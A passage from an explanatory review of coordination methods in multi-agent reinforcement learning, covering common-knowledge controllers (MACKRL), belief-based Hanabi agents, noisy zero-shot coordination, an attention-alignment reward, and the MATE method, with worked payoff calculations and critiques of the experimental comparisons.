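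Any rule that uses only common knowledge gives A and B the same answer. If the rule is that the robot nearer the ball kicks it while the other runs towards the goal, each works out both parts and performs its own. If the rule involves chance, they use the same list of random numbers, received beforehand. They have the same rule because they trained together and each kept a copy. In that respect the rule is a convention, and a robot from another training run might not share it.

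### Who decides for whom

A pair of agents usually has more common knowledge than a large team does. An agent acting alone can use everything it has observed, but it cannot be sure what its partners will do. MACKRL handles this trade-off with a tree of controllers, each a trained policy.

1. The pair selector splits the team into a pair and a single agent, using only what all three have in common, which may be nothing. Say it pairs A with B.
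2. The pair controller looks at what A and B have in common. It either picks an action for each of them or delegates the choice.
3. If it delegates, A and B each choose alone, using everything they have observed. C, who has no partner this time, does the same.

A and B each run these steps separately and get the same result at every step they share. The tree includes independent play as a special case, in which the pair controllers always delegate. Its main drawback is the number of possible pairings, which reaches 10,395 for eleven agents. Limiting the selector to a few randomly drawn pairings slowed learning but did not prevent it.

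### A small game with common and private information

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first tested the tree in a game where two players each choose one of five options at the same time and share the payoff. A coin toss decides whether they play game A or game B. Each cell lists the payoff in game A, then in game B. The values come from Schroeder de Witt's 2021 thesis, *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

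| | Second player: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.2 |
| **4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **5** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Each player had a 75 percent chance of seeing which game they were playing. Sometimes a public signal showed the game to both players. Otherwise each player saw it or missed it independently, so even when both saw it, neither could tell that the other had. The researchers varied how much of the information came from the public signal.

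MACKRL scored the same as independent learners when none of the players' information was common knowledge. When all of it was, MACKRL matched a central controller that pooled both players' observations. When only some of it was, MACKRL beat both the independent learners and a joint policy that used common knowledge alone.

The payoffs show what common knowledge can and cannot contribute here. Players who both know the game can earn 1. Players who know nothing can do no better than a fixed pair of choices that earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other. When all the information is public, the most any team can expect is therefore

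3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.875.

But a team can get the same expected payoff without any common knowledge. The first player always chooses option 1, whatever it sees, which makes it predictable to the second player. The second player chooses option 1 in game A and option 5 in game B, and guesses when it has seen nothing. It sees the game three times in four, so the expected payoff is again 0.875.

Where all the information is public, then, any lead over independent learners arises because those learners fail to find this rule by trial and error. The payoffs make the rule hard to find. Early in training a partner acts almost at random, and with a random partner in game B, the first player earns 0.4 on average from option 3 and only 0.24 from option 1. Independent learners are therefore likely to drift towards the 0.8 payoff in the middle of the table. A controller that picks both actions together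 can try the better pairs directly.

### StarCraft, and the missing comparison

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) tests cooperation in small battles from StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is nearby. MACKRL was tested on three maps. One had three marines a side and another had eight, and teams win on both by concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. The third had five units of mixed types on each side.

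The experiments compared MACKRL with three methods that used full information about the battle during training but gave each agent its own separate policy. The closest comparison was Central-V, which had the same settings as MACKRL wherever they applied. MACKRL learned faster than Central-V and won more often by the end of training on all three maps. It also learned faster than the other two methods, COMA and QMIX, but its final win rate was about the same as QMIX's. QMIX was the strongest method on these maps at the time, and its agents do not represent any knowledge as common.

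It is also uncertain how much of the speed came from common knowledge. In one training run, the pair controllers learned to delegate when the pair had few enemies in common view and to choose joint actions when it had many, as they should if they were using the common knowledge. But besides using common knowledge, MACKRL let one controller choose actions for two agents at once, which Central-V did not. Running the same tree with the common knowledge blanked out could have separated the two effects.

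They ran no independent learners in StarCraft because earlier tests had found them weak. The same first author and colleagues reported otherwise in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). They trained agents that each learned from their own observations, using an algorithm (PPO) that limits how far a single update can change a policy. The agents won every battle in the median test on the three-marine map. On three much harder maps they won 80, 60 and 90 percent of battles, compared with 0, 9 and 80 percent for a similar method with access to the whole battlefield during training. Without the limit on updates, the independent learners did badly on all six maps in that comparison. The earlier weakness of independent learners therefore had a lot to do with the learning algorithm.

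The 2020 paper suggests that StarCraft battles unfold over many steps, so agents can adjust to one another and seldom have to make matching choices blindly. If so, the battles are a poor test of common knowledge. MACKRL may still learn faster, since it needed at most two million training steps on the marine maps, while the independent agents trained for ten million. But agents using the simpler method could win without the tree, and later work on coordination has mostly built on PPO.

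### A belief that everyone can compute

MACKRL's joint actions do not depend on information that only one agent has seen. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot ignore such information, because each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players work together to lay out five colours of cards, each colour in order from 1 to 5, and a perfect game scores 25. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The partner can learn from both the hint's literal content and the fact that the player chose it.

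Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents a public belief, which assigns a probability to every possible set of hidden cards based only on what every player has seen. All players can compute the same public belief, so no agent has to model what its partners believe about its own beliefs.

An agent that acted on the public belief alone would ignore what only it can see. In 2013, Nayyar and colleagues proposed a solution for control problems in general. Their method uses the public belief to choose a table of instructions, with an action for every hand the acting player might see. Everyone knows the table, but only the acting player knows which entry applies.

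Suppose Anna can see that the newest card in Ben's hand is playable, and the public belief gives this a probability of one quarter. The table tells her to hint "red" if the card is playable and to discard otherwise. She hints "red". Ben, who has the same table, rules out every hand for which she would have discarded, and the probability rises from one quarter to one. The red cards she pointed out may be entirely different ones. In general, after an action u, the new probability of a hand h is

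P(h | u) ∝ P(h) if the table assigns u to h, and 0 otherwise.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates a theorem of Nayyar and colleagues that a team deciding this way can, in principle, achieve the same best reward as in the original problem. But the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of possible private observations. A player with two actions and two possible observations has 2² = 4 tables. A two-player game of Hanabi can begin with any of 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, so Foerster and colleagues trained a network to fill in the table one entry at a time, and estimated the belief card by card from sampled hands.

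| | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Action Decoder** | 24.174 | 58.6% |
| **Best network without the action-based belief** | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| **FireFlower, a hand-written program** | 23.37 | 52.6% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because that network also received a belief worked out from hints and card counts. The new agent, which also draws conclusions from its partner's choice of action, scored about a quarter of a point higher, though some of that gain may come from exploring differently in training. In its games, roughly 40 percent of the information about hidden cards came through conventions. In one convention, which resembled Anna's, the partner played its newest card more than 80 percent of the time after a hint of "red" or "yellow".

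This depends on both players having the same table, and the score of 24.174 measures only self-play. A newcomer who took "red" to mean only red would leave the card unplayed and send misleading signals with every hint they gave.

A successor, *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2019. The goal then shifted to zero-shot coordination. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a training method for this goal that shuffles interchangeable features of a game, such as the colours in Hanabi, so that agents cannot form arbitrary conventions about particular colours. Off-belief learning, from 2021, removes such conventions by computing rewards from imagined histories that do not depend on the partners' actual policy. Researchers now judge methods of this kind mainly by cross-play.

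### When agents disagree about what is common

MACKRL's guarantee holds only if no agent's sensors make errors. Schroeder de Witt points out in his thesis that glare, heat or a different software version could make two real robots perceive the same scene differently. The worst case is when they disagree about whether something is there. One robot then starts its half of a joint action, and the other never begins.

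Shared random numbers help agents coordinate when their estimates differ slightly. If A's estimate gives the joint choice of going left a probability of 0.60 and B's gives it 0.55, both draw the same number between 0 and 1, and each goes left if the number is below its own probability. They choose differently only when the number falls between 0.55 and 0.60. In the matrix game, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues randomly flipped each player's indication of whether the information was public, at rates of up to 10%, and scores declined gradually. They did not test this in StarCraft, and the thesis leaves realistic sensor noise to later work.

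Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, raised a broader version of the objection. Zero-shot methods usually assume that the task itself is common knowledge, which in practice means training every agent in an identical simulator. Rescue robots from different manufacturers would not share one. In the noisy version of the problem, each agent gets its own inaccurate description of the task, and the agents have common knowledge only of how tasks vary and how large each agent's errors tend to be.

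The method treats the true task as a hidden part of a larger game, and each agent's faulty description of the task as a private observation, like a card that only one player sees. The larger game is common knowledge, so existing training methods work on it unchanged. The agents therefore share knowledge of how errors arise rather than of the true task.

In the simplest of four test games, two agents see three levers, each with a noisy label of its value. If they pull the same lever, they earn its true value; otherwise they lose 2 points. In a longer version, they play 16 rounds and see each other's previous choice. Agents trained by ordinary self-play generally did badly with new partners. Agents trained with noise did well with partners whose errors were as large as their own, but when one agent had accurate labels and the other did not, the pair did only as well as two poorly informed agents.

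A third group had also trained with partners whose accuracy varied. In the 16-round game, a pair with one perfectly informed member did about as well as a pair with two. In the single-round game, the extra training made almost no difference, because the agents had no time to learn from each other's choices. The way these agents improved looks much like the chimpanzees' leader-follower strategy, and again neither partner has to establish that a fact is common knowledge.

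MACKRL's proof assumes that each agent knows exactly how far the others can see, and another of the games drops that assumption. Two agents stand on opposite sides of a barrier and earn points when they occupy mirror-image squares and each correctly names a secret token that the other carries. Squares farther from the barrier earn more points, but agents that move too far apart can no longer see each other's tokens. Each agent knows its own range but receives the correct range for its partner only half the time. Agents that had trained with varied partners still coordinated well across different ranges, so agents can learn to stay within sight of each other without knowing exactly how far their partners can see.

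These results only partly answer the objection, because Anwar and colleagues mostly add noise to the description of the task, while a robot's camera can go wrong at any moment. Training one partner for varied noise helped little unless the other had the same training. Coordination on the levers also got worse as the group grew from two agents to five, and noise made the decline steeper. The researchers call their investigation preliminary.

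Differences between training programs seem to matter less. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents with Other-Play using 22 variants of the code, and kept the 11 that played competently with their own partners. Agents from different variants scored 4.85 together on average, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same variant. But all the agents trained in the same game, so the test doesn't address the noisy-task problem.

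Another approach is to vary the training tasks and rely less on an explicit model of what agents share. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains an agent with many partners in many computer-generated settings, and reports that it can cope with a new partner and a new setting at the same time. Training the agent to predict what will happen next also helped. The agent's internal representation encoded a partner's general skill, but not what that partner was about to do.

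Other recent designs deal with agents that cannot see each other and so have no common knowledge under MACKRL's rule. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) has each agent infer where an unseen partner is and what it is doing. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) trains agents that can observe only one thing at a time to each estimate their team's state by watching the same outside actor. The actor gives the team a common reference point, but the agents' attention is only aligned rather than joint, because an agent watching the actor cannot see its teammates at the same moment.

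## Agents rewarded for attending to the same things

In *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) gave agents an extra reward when their attention fell on the same parts of a scene. Unlike MACKRL's agents, these agents do not calculate what they know in common. The researchers wanted to reduce the trial and error needed to learn to cooperate. Agents often discover the benefit of cooperating only if they all happen to try the right actions at once, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, three agents with five actions each have 125 combinations at every step.

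### How the network produces an attention map

The agents move around a grid, and each sees all of it. For every square, an agent receives codes for the object's type (such as a coin, a wall or another agent) and colour. Its network then processes these codes in four steps.

1. It computes features for each square from the square and its neighbours, and attaches a code for the square's position.
2. It forms a query, a list of numbers that depends on what has happened so far in the episode.
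3. It scores each square by comparing the query with the square's features, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the information from all the squares in proportion to their weights. The agent chooses its next action from this sum, its own position and direction, and its memory of earlier steps.

The conversion in step 3 is called a softmax. If square i has score sᵢ, its weight is

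aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Three squares with scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 have exponentials of about 8, 1 and 1, so their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. These weights form the attention map. The network runs four queries in parallel, and the agent's map is the average of the four resulting maps. Saying that an agent attends to a stag means only that the stag's square has a large weight, and therefore a large influence on what the agent does next.

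### The bonus for similar maps

Lee and colleagues measured how far apart two maps P and Q are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each map with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/M(x)], where M = ½(P + Q).

Suppose one agent attends mostly to the first of three squares and the other mostly to the second, so that their maps are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The first sum is

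0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.460 − 0.150 + 0 = 0.31,

and the second is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is about 0.31 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical maps have a divergence of zero, and maps with no overlap reach the maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69.

At each step, every agent receives its own reward from the task plus β times a shared term:

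r = − Σⱼ Σₖ JSD(Aⱼ, Aₖ)

where Aⱼ is agent j's map and β sets the strength of the bonus. Strictly speaking, the bonus is a penalty that shrinks to zero as the maps become identical. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the two agents in the example have r ≈ −0.62. Because maps are noisy early in training, β started at zero and rose to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps. Even at full strength, the mismatch in the example costs each agent only 0.0062 per step, so it would take about 160 such steps to cancel out one point of task reward.

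The formula does not account for what the agents attend to. Two agents that attend to the same empty corner, or spread their attention evenly over the grid, also have a divergence of zero. Only the task reward encourages the agents to attend to something useful.

### Four tasks

Three of the tasks required coordination, and the fourth tested whether agents could learn from an expert.

- In Meetup, three agents have to gather at one of several landmarks. Each earns reward for moving closer to whichever landmark is currently nearest to the whole group, and a bonus point when all of them are next to the same one.
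- In ColorGather, agents collect coins of three colours. The first coin always earns a reward, and after that only coins of the colour collected most often so far do.
- In StagHunt, a berry is worth one point to the agent that picks it up. A stag is worth five points to each of two agents, but one has to stand next to it while the other steps onto it.
- In TaskList, an agent has to find a key and use it on a door, then fetch a ball, open a box, put the ball down and walk to a goal, in that order. It needs no help, but it is unlikely to find the whole sequence by chance. Two novices learned this task alongside an agent that had already mastered it.

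Lee and colleagues compared the bonus agents with three others in the coordination tasks. The first used a simpler network without attention and learned independently using PPO. The second used MADDPG, an established method in which a "critic" receives every agent's actions during training. The third, which gave the most informative comparison, used the same attention network as the bonus agents but trained without the bonus.

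| | Attention network alone | Effect of adding the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Meetup** | Beat the simpler network and MADDPG | Faster learning and a higher final score |
| **ColorGather** | Beat the simpler network and MADDPG | None |
| **StagHunt** | Collected only berries | Learned to hunt the stag |
| **TaskList** | Learned faster with an expert than alone | Learned faster still |

Much of the improvement over older methods therefore came from the network. It can filter out irrelevant squares, which helps an agent whether or not other agents attend to the same squares. Lee and colleagues also tuned their own agents' settings but ran MADDPG with its defaults, which makes their agents' lead over MADDPG weaker evidence.

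The bonus made the clearest difference in StagHunt, where none of the other methods produced agents that hunted the stag. Lee and colleagues say it did not help in ColorGather because picking up the wrong colour carries no penalty, so agents can do well by going for the nearest coins. The results come from only five sets of agents per method, but a change from never hunting the stag to hunting it is unlikely to be due to chance.

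In TaskList, the bonus probably worked differently. An expert's attention map shows which object matters next, and a novice earns more when its own map resembles the expert's. The reward therefore passes on some of what the expert has learned, even though the novice never sees the expert's map.

Lee and colleagues also tested the best set of agents from each method in altered environments, with extra walls, more landmarks or different numbers of coins. The bonus agents generally did as well as the others or better, and far better when there were only stags. When there were only berries, they did worse than the agents that had learned to ignore stags and specialise in berries. The agents still played with the partners they had trained with, so only the environments were new in these tests, which Lee and colleagues call "zero-shot".

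### Does attending together lead to acting together?

Lee and colleagues suggest that agents attending to the same object are more likely to try actions related to it at the same moment, and so to discover the rewards of cooperation by chance. The payoffs in StagHunt make this plausible. If a berry and a stag take about the same effort, going for the stag is the better choice only if the partner turns up more than one time in five, a much lower threshold than Anna's three in four. But a partner moving at random will seldom be beside the stag, so each agent learns to pick berries, which makes it an even less likely hunting partner. A bonus that brought both agents to the stag slightly more often could break this cycle, after which the reward for catching the stag would reinforce hunting it.

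Lee and colleagues' sample maps fit this account. In Meetup, agents without the bonus attended to several landmarks, while those with it attended to one another and to the landmark where they were meeting. In StagHunt, agents without the bonus attended to berries, while those with it attended to the stag and the squares around it. In ColorGather, agents attended to their own surroundings with or without the bonus. Of the three tasks, the bonus improved performance only in Meetup and StagHunt, where it visibly changed attention.

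But these maps show agents after training, while the explanation concerns what happened before they could hunt. Any agent that has learned to hunt a stag will probably attend to it, however it learned. Other research shows a strong link between learned behaviour and attention. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in a version of the video game Pong, attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late in training, as performance improved. According to *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), simulated drivers rewarded for following a route gave it 4.7 times as much attention as drivers without that reward. To support their account, Lee and colleagues would need maps from early in training that show both agents attending to the stag before they began to catch it.

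The bonus may also have worked by changing where agents stood. Their actions include moving and picking up objects but not shifting attention, so the bonus most directly reinforces moves that lead to matching attention maps. If agents attend mainly to their own surroundings, as they did in ColorGather, their maps match best when they stand close together, so the bonus rewards staying close. That would help in Meetup, where gathering is the whole task, and in StagHunt, where both agents have to reach the stag. It would do little for agents collecting coins, and it could do harm when two agents have only berries to compete for. This explanation fits the results about as well as the one based on attention. Testing a bonus for standing close together, calculated without any maps, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

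Another useful control would reward agents for matching maps taken from unrelated episodes. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes a similar check on a model that answers questions about images, trained with records of where people looked. When the researchers shuffled the records among the examples, the model's match with human gaze almost disappeared, but its accuracy fell only from 55.9 to 55.8 percent. Without this check, they could easily have credited the accuracy to the gaze records.

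### Aligned attention without awareness

The training program compares the agents' attention maps and adds the result to their rewards, but no agent receives another's map as an input. An agent can see where its partner is standing and remember where the partner has been, and it might learn to guess the partner's next move from that. But the design doesn't require it to represent what the partner is attending to, let alone that the two are attending together. Even in Meetup, where the agents attended to one another, an agent that gives weight to its partner's square takes in where the partner is, not what the partner is attending to.

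The bonus therefore produces aligned attention rather than joint attention. Lee and colleagues define joint attention as inferring what another agent is attending to and purposefully coordinating with it, and they accept that their mechanism is not directly equivalent to the human ability. The agents are more like two people on the platform who have each learned separately that they are rewarded for watching herons.

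The bonus helped the agents find a good joint habit, which they had lacked. It can't have helped by telling them something about the scene that their partners already knew, because all the agents see the same thing, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation in a workshop version of the paper. By MACKRL's standard, the contents of the grid would already be common knowledge.

An agent that represented attention as shared should treat a cue differently depending on whether it was given during joint attention. *The SocialAI School* (2023) tests this with a simulated partner that names colours. Its cues are helpful after an introductory exchange but random, and often misleading, before it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, without Lee and colleagues' bonus, failed to learn which cues to use.

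### Later alternatives and a revision

Later researchers seem to have looked for alternatives to the bonus more often than they have reused it. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) cite the bonus but propose giving each agent a model of its own attention instead. They draw on a theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its attention and uses the same mechanism to work out what other people are attending to. In their design, a second network learns to predict the result of the agent's attention and can suppress parts of it. This design did best of five in a game in which a team must keep ghosts out of view, but Liu and colleagues call the advantage marginal and the results preliminary. They measured the reward agents earned but did not test whether any agent had worked out what another was attending to.

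*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) argues that a biologically plausible drive towards mutual awareness cannot depend on access to another agent's internal states. The bonus requires such access because it compares the maps inside two networks. Fernando and colleagues instead calculated rewards only from what each agent could observe. Their agents moved around a ring and received a signal when they crossed each other, a fixed object or a decoy that copied the other agent's movements. Rewards for reciprocal behaviour, such as imitating and being imitated, led agents to prefer interacting with each other, while curiosity alone did not. The ring contains no object that both agents can perceive, so their interaction is dyadic and cannot become joint attention.

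Matching attention is also the wrong goal for some tasks. The people who searched a display fastest, for example, looked at different parts of it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025) trained simulated football teams with a penalty for conformity, which pushes players towards different, complementary roles. These teams outperformed teams trained with two other methods, but their players also shared information during the match, so the wins cannot be credited to the penalty alone.

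In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with this bonus performed at chance with new partners. They suggest that agents trained together can learn to align their attention on any arbitrary spot, so the alignment becomes another convention between them. Their revised version lets each agent see its partner's attention map while acting.

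## Agents that see where a new partner is attending

Benintendi and colleagues designed the revised version, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot Teaming), for partners that have never trained together. An agent that sees where its partner is attending can shift its own attention or choose a different action in response.

### A game with nothing to agree on

Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE in a game where two agents must coordinate on a single choice. Both see the same five cards, which differ only in colour and position. Each privately picks a card, and the pair scores 1 if both pick the same one and 0 otherwise. Before choosing, the agents have seven steps in which each can point at cards. An agent observes only the cards and whether the final step has come, so pointing alone conveys nothing.

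Two agents that train together learn to score 1 every time by adopting a convention, such as always picking green or the card on the left. With partners from another training run, they score about 0.2, which is chance level.

Other-Play removes such habits. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are all alike, the strangers can expect only 0.1 points. Now suppose that matching on one of the levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Agents that train together will not settle on that lever, because they can agree on one worth more. But a stranger cannot know which of the nine better levers they agreed on, so pulling one of those earns 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11, on average. Two strangers do better by pulling the 0.9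 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

Other-Play leads agents to that lever by shuffling labels during training. In each episode, the training program draws a random relabelling φ that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two levers with the same payoff. It then looks for policies π¹ and π² that maximise

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the pair's expected score and E_φ is the average over relabellings. The designer has to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that the method can also fail to choose consistently between policies that it rates equally but that do not fit together.

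The card game has no equivalent of the odd lever. All its colours and positions are interchangeable, so whichever card one agent picks, a partner with independently shuffled labels picks the same card one time in five. Every policy therefore earns 0.2 on average. Other-Play removes arbitrary answers, and every answer in this game is arbitrary, so the agents have nothing to learn.

### Removing conventions with randomness

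MATE's strongest rival prevents conventions without needing a list of relabellings. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used ordinary PPO but pushed agents unusually hard to keep their choices random. They measured randomness by entropy,

H = − Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, and a coefficient α sets how much it counts in training. After training, each agent simply takes its most probable action.

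One of their examples shows why this makes strangers compatible. Two players each choose one of three options. They earn 2 if both choose option 1 or both choose option 2, lose 2 if one chooses option 1 and the other option 2, and earn 1 if either chooses option 3. Separate self-play runs settle on either option 1 or option 2, so agents from different runs average zero when paired. But with a partner that chooses at random, options 1 and 2 each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, while option 3 always earns 1. Agents that train with a sufficiently random partner therefore learn to favour option 3, which works with any stranger.

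Forkel and colleagues prove that for any game there is a level of α above which idealised training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point. The proof covers agents that store a separate number for each action in each situation, while the evidence for networks comes from experiments. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with α = 0.01 scored 24.51 with their own partners but only 15.45 with strangers. Those trained with α = 0.05 scored 24.48 and 24.45. The best earlier score with strangers was 24.30, from a method designed for playing with them.

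Too much randomness can also make a good joint action look bad. In another of their examples, a sender sees a cat or a dog, and the pair gains 10 points if a guesser names it correctly and loses 10 if not. The sender can reveal the animal, which deducts c points, or end the game for a guaranteed 1 point. If the guesser is right with probability q after a reveal, revealing is worth 20q − 10 − c points on average. When c is 3, revealing beats stopping if q is above 0.7, but when c is 8, q has to be above 0.95. A guesser kept random during training is seldom that reliable, so the sender learns to stop, even though revealing would earn 2 points with a guesser that was always right. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn effectively.

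In the card game, all five cards do equally well with a random partner, so high entropy gives the agents no reason to prefer any of them.

### How MATE works

MATE combines Other-Play with an attention network like that of Lee and colleagues, adapted to images. It also shows each agent its partner's attention map and adds a training loss that ties attention to objects.

Because of the relabelling, the training program has to convert each agent's map before passing it on. Suppose agent A attends to the middle card on the table. In A's shuffled view, that card is first in the row and yellow, while in agent B's view it is fourth and blue. The program undoes A's shuffle and applies B's, so B receives a map with most of its weight on the fourth card. B learns which card A is attending to, but not the card's position or colour in A's view. Each agent receives its partner's map from the previous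 step, so the two can respond to each other throughout an episode.

The loss needs a detector that finds the objects relevant to the task, which are the cards in this game. It adds up the attention that falls on each object, giving agent i a share pᵢ(e) for object e. It then compares these shares with a target qⱼ(e), based on what the partner j attends to now and later in the episode:

L = − (1/2T) Σᵢ Σₜ Σₑ qⱼ(e) ln pᵢ(e),

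where T is the number of steps. An object's weight in the target is η^δ, where δ is the number of steps until the partner next attends mainly to it. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. In the card game, η was 0.9. If the partner attends to one card now and to a different one only in two steps' time, the weights are 1 and 0.9² = 0.81, and the target shares are about 0.55 and 0.45. If the partner stays with one card until the end, that card has the whole target.

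The program can calculate this target only after the episode, so an agent must learn to anticipate its partner's attention from the maps it has received. The loss can fall to zero only if both agents settle on one object. Unlike the 2021 bonus, the loss gives no credit for attending to the same empty corner, and it adjusts the agents' attention directly instead of through the reward.

### Results in the card game

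Benintendi and colleagues trained 48 pairs with each method.

| | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary PPO** | Perfect | Chance |
| **Other-Play** | Chance | Chance |
| **Attention bonus from 2021** | Perfect | Chance |
| **MATE** | 0.872 ± 0.008 | 0.823 ± 0.010 |

The figures after "±" are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average. High entropy also left cross-play at chance, even at extreme settings. The bonus did no better at any of eight strengths from 0.0003 to 1. Under MATE, the two agents' attention gradually converged on one card, which both then picked.

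MATE's result is clear, but the comparison with the other methods is less informative than it looks, because none of them gives an agent any information about its partner. They could beat chance with strangers only if separate training runs happened to share a bias towards some card. The failure of the 2021 bonus in this game is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with strangers in StagHunt, where agents can watch each other move.

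Each ablation removed one part of MATE, and each returned cross-play to chance. Without relabelling, agents scored perfectly with their own partners by using conventions. Without the partner's map, they did no better than Other-Play agents.

Agents trained without the object loss also performed at chance, which Benintendi and colleagues take to mean that attention means nothing to a stranger unless training ties it to objects. But the map would still have shown B where A's attention fell in B's own view. The agents may have failed to learn how to use it when their only feedback was a 1 or a 0 at the end of each game. The object loss trains them to converge on one card, which is most of the task. Training agents without this loss but with a small reward for each step towards agreement would help to separate these explanations.

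### Foraging and cooking

In Level-Based Foraging, two agents collect apples on a 12-by-12 grid, and an apple counts only if both agents load it together. Benintendi and colleagues used eight apples and halved the usual time limit to 50 steps, so agents that headed for different apples lost much of their time. Other-Play's relabellings were mirror images of the grid.

Over 12 training runs, MATE scored 0.460 ± 0.002 in self-play and 0.446 ± 0.003 in cross-play, while ordinary PPO scored 0.356 ± 0.057 and 0.229 ± 0.068. High entropy improved on ordinary PPO in both tests. Other-Play narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play but lowered the self-play score. These results are stronger evidence for MATE than those from the card game, because every agent could see the whole grid, including its partner's movements. MATE agents attended to the same apple and then went to collect it, while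 Other-Play agents mostly attended to their own surroundings.

The third test used Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. Researchers have often used it to test coordination with new partners, but in *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that it is poorly suited to this. Agents mostly fail with new partners because those partners lead them into situations they never met in training, such as a plate on an unfamiliar counter. Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from situations that other pairs had reached, without training new partners together. In one kitchen, this raised the score with new partners (cross-play) from 59 to 140.

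Their new version hides information, so agents have to learn it from each other. MATE's test used a kitchen called Demo Cook Simple, where only one agent can see the recipe. The other has to work it out from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

MATE had the highest average with new partners, 132.2 ± 3.0 over 12 runs. The last column gives its lead over each of the others, with a standard error that combines the errors of the two averages.

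| | Cross-play score | MATE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary PPO** | 104.2 ± 17.8 | 28.0 ± 18.1 |
| **Other-Play** | 116.8 ± 10.9 | 15.4 ± 11.3 |
| **High entropy** | 125.3 ± 14.4 | 6.9 ± 14.7 |

MATE's lead over high entropy is less than half its standard error, so the two may do equally well. High entropy did have some advantage, because its reported score comes from whichever setting did best with strangers. MATE's other leads are less than twice their standard errors. Its small error suggests that it works more consistently, which matters for an agent that cannot choose its partners. But MATE agents did worse with their own partners, scoring 143.3 ± 1.4 compared with 167.6 ± 8.3 for ordinary PPO agents.

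MATE could pass on little information about attention in the kitchen. It shared attention only within the receiver's field of view, because a wider map could have revealed the recipe. The agents' fields of view overlapped in an average of only 262 of 400 steps, and the overlap then covered about 11 of the 50 squares each agent could see.

Other changes to training made a larger difference in this kitchen. Other-Play averaged 47 with strangers in Gessler and colleagues' tests but 116.8 here. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the higher score to centring each agent's view on itself, which prevented agents from forming habits tied to fixed places. Gessler and colleagues had raised the cross-play score of ordinary agents from 36 to 112 just by varying the starting situations. The MATE experiments did not include that method, and they removed MATE's parts one at a time only in the card game,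 so it is unclear what gave MATE its advantage in foraging and cooking.

### Would any channel do?

The attention map is a communication channel that the rival agents did not have. A fair test of attention would give the rivals a different channel that they could also use to refer to objects.

The card game already contains one, because the agents point at cards. Suppose each could see where the other had just pointed, and both used a simple rule. If they pointed at different cards, each tosses a coin to decide whether to switch to its partner's card or stay with its own. They agree whenever exactly one of them switches, which happens half the time, and then they stay put. They start on different cards four times in five and have seven chances to fix this, counting the final choice. The probability that they still disagree at the end is

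0.8 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.006,

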